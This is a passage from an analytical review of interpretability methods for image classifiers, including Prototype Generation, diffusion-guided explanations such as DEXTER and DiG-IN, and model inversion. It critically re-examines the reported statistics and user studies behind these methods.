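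In *Prototype Generation*, the reply from Leap Labs, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) object that every evaluation has this weakness, because two models can also perform identically on a test set and differ on some later input. This is correct, but if a test set is a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, its error rate estimates the model's future error rate with a calculable margin. A visualization provides no such estimate. Both sides recommend something similar in practice. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations alongside other methods, to explore rather than to confirm, and Tagade and Rumbelow call them a complement to quantitative tests.

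The theorems also suggest that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on 84 units with data on how well people interpreted them. People did somewhat better on units where the search began in a nearly straight line (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the first turn and the interpretability score). Straightness over the whole search showed no relation to interpretability, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

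### How Prototype Generation works

Tagade and Rumbelow accepted the path check and tried to build a method that passes it. They define a prototype as an input that maximizes the logit of a class while keeping the model's internal activations close to those of natural inputs. Their search differs from the 2017 recipe in several ways:

1. Fill a 224 × 224 image with random values.
2. Adjust it until the logits are balanced, so that the model considers every class about equally likely. The aim is to keep the starting image from favoring any class.
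3. Apply the preprocessing that the model expects. For ImageNet models, this means rescaling the pixels with the average and spread of the training set.
4. Randomly rescale, rotate and shift the image.
5. Compute the loss, which is the negative of the class logit plus a penalty for large differences between neighboring pixels (the high-frequency loss).
6. Adjust the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 3 for 512 steps.

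The search adjusts the pixels directly, while the 2017 recipe adjusts the waves that make up the image. Tagade and Rumbelow say the wave encoding makes visualizations unrepresentative of their class. But their method also changes the starting image, the penalty and the transformations, so comparing the two complete methods doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

The transformations are far stronger than those in the 2017 recipe. The image can shrink or grow by 30%, rotate by up to 180 degrees and shift by up to half its width. Rotations this large suit a goldfish, which is recognizable upside down, but would suit a classifier of handwritten digits less well, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Shifts this large could also hide a trigger that works only in one corner of the image.

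### The measurements

Tagade and Rumbelow made prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes on two networks, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. For each class they also averaged the activations of 100 photographs, and then measured how close various images came to this average. These are the Spearman similarities, averaged over all layers:

| Compared with the average of a class | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
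| Prototype of the class | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

Prototypes came closer to the average than photographs did. Tagade and Rumbelow also give three examples from ResNet-18 in which the older recipe does much worse:

| Class | Prototype | 2017 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
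| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three older visualizations score below 0.41, the average for photographs of unrelated classes. This agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues had found on InceptionV1. The improvement over the older visualizations is large.

The paper sets two formal conditions for a prototype. First, its Spearman similarity to the class average should be at least as high as that of any photograph in the class, in every layer. Second, its L1 distance from the average, which is the sum of the absolute differences between activations, should be no greater than a photograph's. Unlike Spearman similarity, L1 distance also depends on how strong the activations are, which is useful because overly strong activations are a known problem with synthesized images.

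Prototypes met the Spearman condition in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 (57%) and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1 (66%). They had the smaller L1 distance in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 (82%) and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1 (67%). The paper also states that prototypes had higher path similarity than natural images in all layers of ResNet-18. This is consistent with the 38-layer count only if that count used a stricter requirement, such as higher similarity than every individual photograph.

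The differences between these numbers are also small. On ResNet-18, photographs of the right class scored 0.50 and photographs of the wrong class 0.41, a difference of 0.09. Dividing by that difference gives a prototype at 0.54 a normalized score of (0.54 − 0.41) / 0.09 ≈ 1.4, which looks more impressive than a raw gain of 0.04 over photographs of the right class. Tagade and Rumbelow's plots of the raw values show the three lines close together through most of the network and far apart only at the end.

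### Tuning on photographs of goldfish

The researchers needed photographs to develop the method, although the paper's subtitle describes the interpretability as "data independent" and using the finished method requires only the model and its preprocessing. They tried 125 combinations of transformations (five settings each for scaling, rotation and shifting) on the goldfish class of ResNet-18. For each combination, they compared the resulting prototype with the average activations of 100 real goldfish photographs, then kept the combination with the highest Spearman similarity.

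They therefore chose the settings using the same measure that they later used as evidence. The result isn't circular, because goldfish wasn't one of the 11 classes in the main experiment and InceptionV1 wasn't used in the tuning. The settings carried over to new classes and to a second network. However, both networks were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show that the settings would work for a classifier of chest scans. An auditor without any scans could still run the search, but couldn't repeat the tuning or check whether the classifier processes the prototypes like real scans.

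The exact choice among the better settings may not matter much. The top five scored between 0.560 and 0.564, even though one rotated the image by up to 180 degrees and others by at most 30.

### What closeness to an average shows

A simple model shows that any sufficiently average image would score higher than real photographs, so such a score is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the activations that a photograph produces in some layer are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and equally strong variation specific to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the activations from 100 photographs removes nearly all the individual variation, so one photograph has a correlation of about 0.71 with the average. An image that produces only the shared pattern has a correlation of almost 1 with the average, higher than any photograph, because it lacks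 the details that make each photograph different.

The average activations of a class can also be unlike those of every member. Suppose half the photographs in a class give activations of 10 and 0 in two units, and the other half give 0 and 10. The average is 5 and 5, and every photograph has an L1 distance of 10 from it. An image with faint traces of both features that gave 5 and 5 would have a distance of 0, although no photograph in the class gives those activations.

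Zhou and colleagues list a related problem, "typical set mismatch", among the biases of activation maximization. The most probable image can differ from nearly all the images one would encounter. If the 150,528 numbers in an image were drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the most probable image would be all zeros, a uniform gray. But a random image would almost always have a norm close to √150,528 ≈ 388, far from the gray image's norm of 0.

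For a tester, the main drawback is that averages hide rare features. If a spurious cue appears in one in 100 training photographs, it barely affects the class's average activations, so an image could match them well without showing the cue.

Prototype Generation's search maximizes the logit and penalizes rough images. It has no term that pulls the activations toward an average, and photographs influenced only the choice of transformations. The similarity in Tagade and Rumbelow's table is therefore more informative than if the method had optimized for it directly. It is good evidence that their images avoid the very unnatural activations that Geirhos and colleagues found.

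The path check doesn't show which parts of a prototype matter to the network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that real photographs pass the check by definition. Yet a tester can't tell from a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder whether the network is responding to the bird or the feeder. The same can be true of a prototype that passes the check. Tagade and Rumbelow also say that they do not address models deliberately altered to produce misleading visualizations.

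### Gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow tested more directly whether prototypes lead to correct predictions about real images. They used ResNet-18 and two ImageNet classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the square graduation cap).

The prototype of the academic gown prominently showed a lighter-skinned face. The researchers predicted that the model would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 images of each group from the internet, trying to match them in quality, setting and size. The model correctly labeled 72.5% of the images with lighter-skinned people and 60% of those with darker-skinned people. It gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.62 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

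A difference of 12.5 points is weak evidence with groups this small. Its standard error is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.094

or about 9.4 points. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z ≈ 1.3, while the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. If the model were equally accurate on both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favor of darker-skinned people to 31 points in favor of lighter-skinned people. If the true difference is 12.5 points, a study would need about 220 images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

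The reported 72.5% is also inconsistent with a group of 50 images, since it would equal 36.25 images. Both 72.5% and 60% would be possible with 40 images in each group, as 29 out of 40 and 24 out of 40. In that case, z would fall to about 1.2.

Tagade and Rumbelow also looked at the ImageNet training photographs and report that lighter-skinned people are overrepresented in them. This supports the guess they made about the data from a synthesized image, but it doesn't show whether the model is less accurate for darker-skinned people. Checking the guess also required the training data, which the method is meant to work without.

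The second prediction was that the model would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present, because the face was much weaker in the mortarboard prototype than in the gown prototype. The researchers made sure that none of the images with faces also contained a gown.

| ResNet-18 on images of mortarboards | Without a face | With a face |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 92.3% | 70.5% |
| Average probability of "mortarboard" | 0.77 | 0.67 |
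| Average probability of "academic gown" | 0.05 | 0.25 |

This result is better because the difference is 21.8 points and the model moved toward the specific wrong answer that the researchers had predicted. The paper gives no group sizes for this test, but with 50 images in each group, z would be about 2.9, well above the usual significance threshold. The cause is still a little uncertain, because a mortarboard in a picture with a face is probably on someone's head, where it may look smaller or appear at a different angle than one lying on a table. Covering the face in the same photographs would separate the effect of the face from the effect of the mortarboard's size and angle.

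Two classes out of 1,000 are also too few to show how often prototypes lead to correct predictions. A person who knew that graduation photographs tend to show faces, gowns and caps together might have guessed the second failure without seeing a prototype. To measure what prototypes add, a study would have to compare the predictions of people who had seen them with those of people who had seen only the class names.

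### Later work

Leap Labs turned the method into a product. Its launch post said that "heuristics aren't enough" and described an engine that takes a model, ideally along with its training data, and returns explanations that people can read. Some heuristics remained, according to the documentation for the *Leap Interpretability Engine*. The balanced starting image is off by default, although the documentation says that turning it on keeps the starting image from biasing the prototypes. Users must also set the high-frequency penalty by hand, raising it if the prototypes look noisy and lowering it if they look blurry. Without data they must judge this by eye, and a clean-looking picture may still produce unnatural activations.

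The tool also reports "entanglement" (which other classes share features with a prototype) and tries to isolate the shared features. This automates the comparison that led to the mortarboard prediction. According to the documentation, unexpected entanglement is a very good indicator of where a model is likely to make mistakes, but no measurements are given. Leap Labs explains on the page for an earlier version that users can request several prototypes of one class. Tagade and Rumbelow also entered their method in a competition to identify planted faults. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) cautions that prototypes may be hard to use for this at scale.

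Other researchers have measured internal similarity for their own methods instead of repeating the Leap Labs experiments. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a real photograph and raises a logit, with a penalty that keeps the activations in an early layer close to the original ones. The paper applies the path check with a different correlation measure and finds, as Geirhos and colleagues did, that conventional visualizations do badly. Its own images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than the photographs did with one another, and the paper calls them "supernatural". The simple model of averages also predicts this, because in that model an image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with a single photograph, while two photographs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

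A moderate penalty gave the best results, and the images it produced did not simply follow the path of the photograph they started from. With no penalty, the images' path drifted toward that of an ordinary visualization. With a very strong penalty, the images were very similar to the class in early layers but less so in later ones.

*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether such images help people choose which of two photographs strongly activates a feature, in cases where the usual example photographs were a poor guide. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with photographs that strongly activate the feature and 50.3% with no explanation, with standard errors of about 5 points each. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage. However, participants were still wrong about four times in ten with accentuated images, even though these images had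 easily passed the path check.

A synthetic image can also resemble real photographs in a network's activations yet be hard for people to recognize. Görgün and colleagues projected activations from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 onto a two-dimensional map for images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Visualizations made with the Fourier encoding all landed in one spot, far from any photograph. DeepInversion's images landed in the right clusters, but the researchers found it hard to recognize a dog in them. Only images from their own method, VITAL, landed in the middle of the clusters and looked like the right breeds, but VITAL needs reference photographs.

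They also asked 58 people to judge the images. In the hardest task, participants described a picture in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This shows that people can name what the pictures show, which is easier than predicting where the classifier will fail.

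*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) makes prototypes without photographs, using FLUX, a pretrained text-to-image generator. For each channel of a classifier, it starts from the class name whose generated images activate the channel most distinctly, then adjusts the numbers that encode this text to maximize a measure it calls purity. Purity is the channel's activation divided by the norm of all the channels' activations, taken at the position where the channel responds most strongly. With two channels at 8 and 6, the purity of the first is 8 / √(8² + 6²) = 0.8, and it would be 1 if the second were 0. The method also learns a rotation that mixes the channels into new ones with clearer meanings. Training alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the text encodings, both to raise purity, and a matching change to the final weights keeps every logit the same.

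Purity replaces a comparison with real photographs, so anyone with the classifier's weights can compute it without a dataset. But it measures only how far one channel dominates the others, and a picture could score 1 while producing activations that no photograph would. The method relies on the generator to keep the pictures realistic.

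## Using image generators to make the test inputs realistic

Smoothness penalties and Fourier encodings are simple priors, and the pictures they produce rarely pass for photographs. A pretrained image generator G is a much stronger prior. It turns a list of numbers z, its latent code, into an image. The tester adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

z* = argmax_z f(G(z))

where f is the logit or unit under study. Each step of the search is

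z ← z + η · Jᵀ · ∇ₓ f(x), with x = G(z)

The gradient ∇ₓ f(x) gives the pixel change that would raise the score fastest. The matrix J describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Multiplying the gradient by Jᵀ converts that pixel change into a change to the code. The search can then only reach images the generator can produce. A generator trained on photographs rarely produces static, so most of the static disappears.

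In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied this to CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of one late layer in CaffeNet, so its code was a list of such activations. They kept each number in the code within a range measured on validation photographs. The pictures looked almost real. The generator also worked well on a similarly designed network that classified places, but it produced worse pictures for networks with other designs.

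One of their pictures, for "lawn mower", contained grass. The researchers argue that this is better evidence of a response to grass than a photograph of a mower on a lawn, because the search didn't have to include grass. But the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, where mowers often stand on grass, so it may have added the grass itself.

The researchers tested how much the generator contributes to the look of the synthesized pictures. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for one network, swapping their color channels for another and blurring them for the third. The synthesized pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly colored or blurry, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator therefore didn't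 simply make every picture look like an ordinary photograph regardless of what the network had learned. However, the alterations affected every photograph in a class, so the test provides little evidence about cues that appear in only a few.

### From latent codes to text prompts

Newer methods use text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn noise into an image step by step, guided by numbers that encode a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) adjusts these numbers directly to produce a soft prompt, which doesn't have to correspond to any real word. It draws new starting noise at every step of the search, so the prompt has to work for many images instead of one.

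For CaffeNet's "bee" class, this search produced flowers without a bee. For "dog sled" it produced dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" it produced the US flag. The 2016 generator still produced bees for the "bee" class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this generator can hide a classifier's biases because it produces only what it learned from its training images.

The two results are compatible. If either a bee or a flower is enough for the classifier, as in the earlier example with the logit max(2a, 3b), each search may find one cue and miss the other. Photographs of flowers without bees would show whether CaffeNet makes this mistake on real images.

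Pennisi and colleagues also automated the search for spurious features. For each of 90 ImageNet classes, they synthesized images for the five most important units. A segmentation model then measured how much of each image showed the object, and a unit counted as spurious if the share was too small. They compared the results with human judgments collected by Singla and Feizi. For animals and other living things, agreement exceeded 80% in classes where people had marked all five units as spurious or none of them. In classes with a mixture, it fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The researchers attribute the drop to the human labels, which is possible, but the comparison can't show whether the labels or the automated method was wrong. They also report that some random starting points get stuck and produce unclear images.

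*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) gives the search more freedom by adjusting the starting noise as well as the text encoding, and by using a separate encoding for each diffusion step. To prevent this freedom from reintroducing adversarial noise, it averages the objective over random crops with added noise.

Their most useful objective compares two classifiers:

maximize p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

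where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to class y. The search starts from Stable Diffusion's picture for the class name and looks for an image that only f assigns to the class. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which chose from the same class names. CLIP labeled

- waffles "waffle iron"
- a stone bridge "steel arch bridge"
- a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon"
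- a bar in outer space "space bar".

The researchers then found similar real images in LAION-5B, a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. CLIP also labeled 14% of the "viaduct" photographs in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". This is strong evidence that the failure occurs naturally, because the search suggested a specific mistake and CLIP also made it on real photographs. The method needs a second classifier that covers the same classes, although replacing that classifier with another made little difference to the errors found.

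Augustin and colleagues can also start from a real photograph and change the activation of one unit while penalizing changes to the object. For a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one unit added sand and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly even though the crab hardly changed. This is closer to an intervention than generating a picture from scratch. Visualizing a unit without a starting photograph requires the training data, because they take the objects for their first prompt from the five training photographs that activate the unit most.

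### How DEXTER finds words for a class

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that people can't read. DEXTER, which Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe as fully data-free, searches for real words instead. One step works like this:

1. Start with a sentence such as "a picture of a" followed by a blank, then "with" and more blanks joined by "and". The longer version has six blanks.
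2. Give the sentence to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A soft prompt of 768 numbers in front of the sentence influences which words BERT prefers. The search adjusts only these numbers.
3. Add random noise to BERT's scores and take the highest-scoring word for each blank. The technique, called Gumbel-softmax, lets a gradient pass through this choice.
4. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture in four diffusion steps.
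5. Run the picture through the target classifier and read off the probability n of the chosen class. The loss is −log n.
6. Work backward through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to get the gradient for the soft prompt, then adjust it.

The gradient is very weak by the time it has passed through all these networks. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore add a second loss that acts on BERT's predictions directly. For each blank, the program remembers the best word so far, yᵢ, and rewards BERT for giving it a higher probability sᵢ(yᵢ):

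L = −log n − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

A word's record is its average loss over all the pictures in which it has appeared. Averaging keeps one picture with an unusually low loss from determining which word is chosen. Suppose "snow" has filled a blank twice, and the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the class. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. If the best word so far has a recorded loss of 0.80, "snow" replaces it.

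To write a report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 generated pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini captions each picture. A second instance of GPT-4o mini receives the class name and the captions, then describes the features that seem to matter and states whether the class is biased.

The search takes about ten minutes per class, and generating 100 pictures and a report takes about another 15 seconds. At that rate, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. The researchers used three H100 graphics processors for their experiments.

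### What the activation scores measure

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise. People had marked all five of the most important units as spurious for 15 classes and as core, meaning part of the object, for the other 15. The score is the number of pictures, out of 100 generated from the final prompt, that the classifier assigns to the target class.

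| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For core-feature classes, typing in the class name worked about as well as ten minutes of searching. DEXTER's advantage is in the spurious-feature classes, where context should matter most. But scores varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 for DEXTER and 39 for the class name. If the two sets of 15 scores were independent, the standard error of the 20-point difference would be

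√((31.2² + 38.9²) / 15) ≈ 12.9

so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Both prompts were tried on the same classes, so a paired test could give a clearer answer. DiffExplainer's low score is hard to interpret because a caption may lose much of what a soft prompt encodes.

Adding the second loss raised the average score over all 30 classes from 12 to 75 with six blanks, and from 24 to 44 with a single blank.

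The score also depends on how well Stable Diffusion draws the object. The prompt "A picture of a puck" scored 0 out of 100. The classifier may need to see an ice rink, or Stable Diffusion may not have drawn a hockey puck at all. A better prompt could raise the score in either case, but the low score would be evidence about the classifier only in the first.

The same problem affects the test of the written reports' accuracy. The researchers added visual cues from each report to the class name and generated new pictures. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points for the gain. Scores improved for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven. The researchers conclude that the reports describe features that matter to the classifier.

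For some classes, the cues look like context. Adding cues about ice hockey gameplay and confrontations between players raised the score for "puck" from 0 to 79. But the largest gain, 81 points for "miniskirt", came from the cue "women wearing miniskirts". This cue repeats the object's name, so it probably just helped Stable Diffusion draw a miniskirt. To show that the classifier relies on context, the researchers would have to keep the object the same and change only its surroundings.

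The score of 81.1 is also higher than DEXTER's own average of 75.4, so someone who knows the class name can do better by combining it with a cue from the report than by using the prompt the search found.

In a user study, 100 online workers compared generated pictures with the regions of real photographs that activate a unit. They more often found similar concepts or context in DEXTER's pictures, and similar shapes, colors or textures in DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. DEXTER's prompts are readable because they use real words, but the results suggest that they miss some visual detail, since DiffExplainer's soft prompts can encode a texture that has no name.

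### Where DEXTER still uses data

DEXTER's search needs no photographs from the tester, but it does need the classifier's gradients. It also relies on BERT, Stable Diffusion and CLIP's text encoder, which others trained on large datasets. Some experiments used the classifier's own dataset as well.

One of these experiments tried to repair classifiers trained on data with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. DEXTER found four words for each class that it searched:

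| Class | Words |
|---|---|
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| Blond | woman, person, head, girl |

None of the words for the bird classes names a bird. This is good evidence that DEXTER can find a strong spurious feature without seeing any of the dataset. The words for "blond" are weaker evidence, since "person" and "head" describe every image in CelebA.

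The next stage did need the dataset. The researchers used CLIP to match the words with its images and sort them into groups, such as waterbirds on land. They then trained a new classifier on these images and their labels, with a method that reduces the error of the worst group instead of the average. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
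| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Worst-group training with the true groups | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Worst-group training with groups from captions of misclassified images | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Worst-group training with groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER finds the words without data, but sorting the images and training the new classifier require data. Carnemolla and colleagues still mark it as the only method in their comparison that uses none. Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from the retraining method, and DEXTER's words work about as well as the true group labels. An auditor without the dataset could report that the classifier associates waterbirds with the sea, but couldn't repair the classifier this way.

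The researchers evaluated DEXTER's written reports on two classifiers that separate faces of people aged 20–29 from those aged 50–59. They trained one on a balanced set and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report for each age group and classifier, and all four were roughly right about whether the class was biased.

The reports also listed biases that nobody had planted. The report on the biased classifier's younger group listed skin tone and idealized facial features before a "slight focus" on men. The original collection, FairFaces, is balanced across seven demographic groups, so the remarks about skin tone may come from Stable Diffusion or the captions rather than the classifier. A tester who didn't know which bias the researchers had planted would have three possible biases to check and no good way to rank them.

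On a scale of 1 to 5, the workers in the user study rated the reports 4.2 and 4.1 for the biased classifier and 3.9 for both age groups of the balanced one. But the workers already knew from the questions whether the classifier had a gender bias and which gender was overrepresented before judging whether the report identified this correctly. The ratings therefore show only that people could find a known answer in the text. Testing whether people could discover the bias from the report would require raters to guess which classifier was biased without being told.

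The researchers also ran the same captioning and reporting steps on the real training images and had a language model rate how similar the two sets of reports were. The scores were 0.92 and 0.91 for the biased classifier, and 0.85 and 0.91 for the balanced one. Two reports with the same structure about faces of the same age would probably score high even if their findings about gender differed. A better baseline would be the similarity between a report on the biased classifier and one made from the balanced training images.

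### Describing features without an image set

DEXTER mostly describes whole classes. In 2026, two groups worked on writing descriptions of individual units or features inside vision models without searching a photo collection for examples.

*LINE* (2026) replaces the gradient with a language model's guesses. The program keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit. In each round, a language model looks at earlier results and proposes a new concept, a text-to-image model draws several pictures of it, and the program records the unit's average activation:

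s_t = (1 / |A_t|) · Σ a

where A_t is the list of activations a for the pictures of concept t. The language model also receives the three best concepts and tries to find a more general description that covers them. If "tulip", "rose" and "daisy" scored highest, for instance, it might propose "flower". The search needs the unit's activations but no gradients. It can only find concepts that the language model proposes and the image model can draw.

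In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) explain an image network's features without generating images. They study models in which the image network passes its activations to a language model. They give the image network a blank white picture, add one feature's direction to the activations at every position in a middle layer, and ask the language model to describe the picture. The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on ImageNet, so the method still requires training on images, but not searching through them for each feature.

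To evaluate a description, the researchers checked whether pictures generated from it activated the feature more strongly than random ImageNet photographs did. For the image network in Google's Gemma 3, the generated picture activated the feature more strongly 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Descriptions based on the five photographs that most activate a feature scored 72% to 79%, depending on how the researchers marked the active regions. Adding the feature's direction while showing those five photographs raised this to as much as 84%.

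The blank picture does help to distinguish features that respond to an object from those that respond to its usual background, which matters for finding spurious features. If a feature responds to branches and its top photographs all show birds on branches, a language model may describe the feature as a bird. One such feature was described from photographs as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank-picture method gave a cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In 125 of them, the description from photographs with heat maps named an animal where the blank-picture method had named the background. The share is probably much lower among all features.

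Somewhat earlier, Yamauchi and colleagues used CLIP to describe their MACO pictures with the closest matches from a list of 130 descriptions. In one example, the method explains a "cat" prediction by "whisker spots", while matching the whole photograph gives "cushions". But language models write the list from the class name and the photograph, so the method can't identify a spurious feature that they leave out.

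These are the requirements of all the methods in this section:

| Method | Access to the model | Data and other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gradients | A generator trained on ImageNet, activation ranges from validation photographs |
| Pennisi and colleagues | Gradients | A text-to-image model |
| Augustin and colleagues | Gradients | Stable Diffusion, plus a second classifier to find disagreements or training photographs to visualize units |
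| Carnemolla and colleagues | Gradients | BERT, Stable Diffusion and a captioning model, plus the labeled dataset for repairs |
| *LINE* | Activations | A language model and a text-to-image model |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Reading and changing activations | An autoencoder trained on ImageNet, a language model connected to the image network |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Gradients and activations | The photograph to explain, 20% of the ImageNet training set, CLIP, language models |

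### Realism and faithfulness

A strong prior makes images easier to read, but harder to use as evidence of what the classifier responds to. Suppose a generator has a single adjustable number z. It draws an object with strength a = z and always adds a background with strength b = 0.8z, because the two usually appeared together in its training photographs. The classifier's logit is 2a, so it ignores the background. Raising z to increase the logit also strengthens the background, so a tester might wrongly report that the classifier relies on the background as a spurious feature.

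The search can also miss a feature that the classifier responds to, such as a trojan's white square, if the generator never draws it. Suppose the logit is 2a + 10c, where c is the strength of the square and a is the strength of another feature. If c = 0 in every picture the generator can make, the search will never find the square, even though it affects the logit most. A search over pixels could in principle find it, though the resulting image might be unreadable.

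Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether biases from BERT or Stable Diffusion affect DEXTER's results. When they started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", the average score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 for an ordinary start. This shows that the search recovers from a bad first word. The experiment doesn't test the associations inside Stable Diffusion, because both searches used the same model.

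Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss a fault if Stable Diffusion can't represent the concept involved, although they didn't encounter this in their evaluations. They did show a related problem when they tried to turn one dog into a Clumber spaniel. Stable Diffusion didn't associate "Clumber" with dogs and drew a person, and the search failed to produce the right breed. Such problems are probably more common with classifiers for chest scans or factory parts, since general-purpose generators are trained on few such images.

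Comparing two classifiers on the same picture helps with the first error. The generator may have added the grass or the sand, but both classifiers receive the same image, so any difference between their answers comes from the classifiers. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make or help with things the generator can't draw.

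## Model inversion: reconstructing what a class looked like in training

The methods so far search for inputs that a model responds to strongly, while model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct the data it learned from. A picture of a bird feeder with a very high "hummingbird" score is a good result for feature visualization, but for inversion only if the training photographs of hummingbirds looked like that.

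The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* says that inversion usually recovers representative examples or attributes, not the whole training set. According to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), the recovered features describe a class rather than particular records, unless the class has only one training example. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes inversion from recovering exact training samples.

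Feature visualization can use any prior p(x) that makes pictures readable. For inversion, p(x) has to match how common image x was in the training data, which a classifier's output doesn't show. Suppose a classifier gives "catamaran" a probability of 0.99 for a catamaran on water and 0.98 for one on a trailer, and the training data has 99 times as many images of catamarans on water as on trailers. Inversion should then return a catamaran on water about 99 times in 100, even though the classifier scores the two almost equally. Inversion methods differ mainly in where they get this prior.

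### From drug doses to faces

Model inversion began in privacy research. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an earlier attack on a model that recommended a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew a patient's dose, age and medical history and wanted to learn a genetic marker. The attack tried every possible value of the marker and scored each one by how well the predicted dose matched the real one, multiplied by how common the value was. It guessed the marker almost as accurately as a model trained on the original data to predict it.

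Trying every possible picture is infeasible, so Fredrikson and colleagues used gradients to search for an image that raised a face recognition model's confidence in a chosen name. Each class in such a model is one person, so a typical image of the class shows that person's face. The search took as little as 1.4 seconds for simple models and 10 to 20 minutes for more complex ones. Online workers then used the reconstructed image to try to pick the person out of a line-up. They succeeded more than 80% of the time for the simplest of three models, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. They did worse for the other two models, but still well above chance.

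### How DeepInversion works

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, which extended the idea to ImageNet classifiers. They wanted substitute images for training or compressing a network when the original dataset is unavailable. Their method minimizes

L = L_class + α₁ · R_smooth + α₂ · R_norm + α₃ · R_feature

L_class is small when the network assigns each image its intended class. R_smooth and R_norm are the smoothness and norm penalties familiar from feature visualization. The new term uses the statistics stored in the batch-normalization layers:

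R_feature = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖

Here μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the means and variances that a batch of synthesized images produces in layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the ones the network recorded during training. A run on ImageNet goes like this:

1. Fill a batch of 1,216 images with random noise and choose a class for each.
2. Run the batch through the network and compute the loss.
3. Adjust all the pixels to reduce the loss.
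4. Repeat for 20,000 steps, which takes about two hours on eight V100 graphics processors.

To measure what each term contributes, the researchers trained a new network using only synthesized images and tested it on real photographs. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| Class term only | 13.6% |
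| With smoothness and norm penalties | 36.6% |
| With the match to stored statistics | 84.2% |
| With a further term that favors images the new network gets wrong | 90.8% |
| Original network, trained on real photographs | 92.3% |

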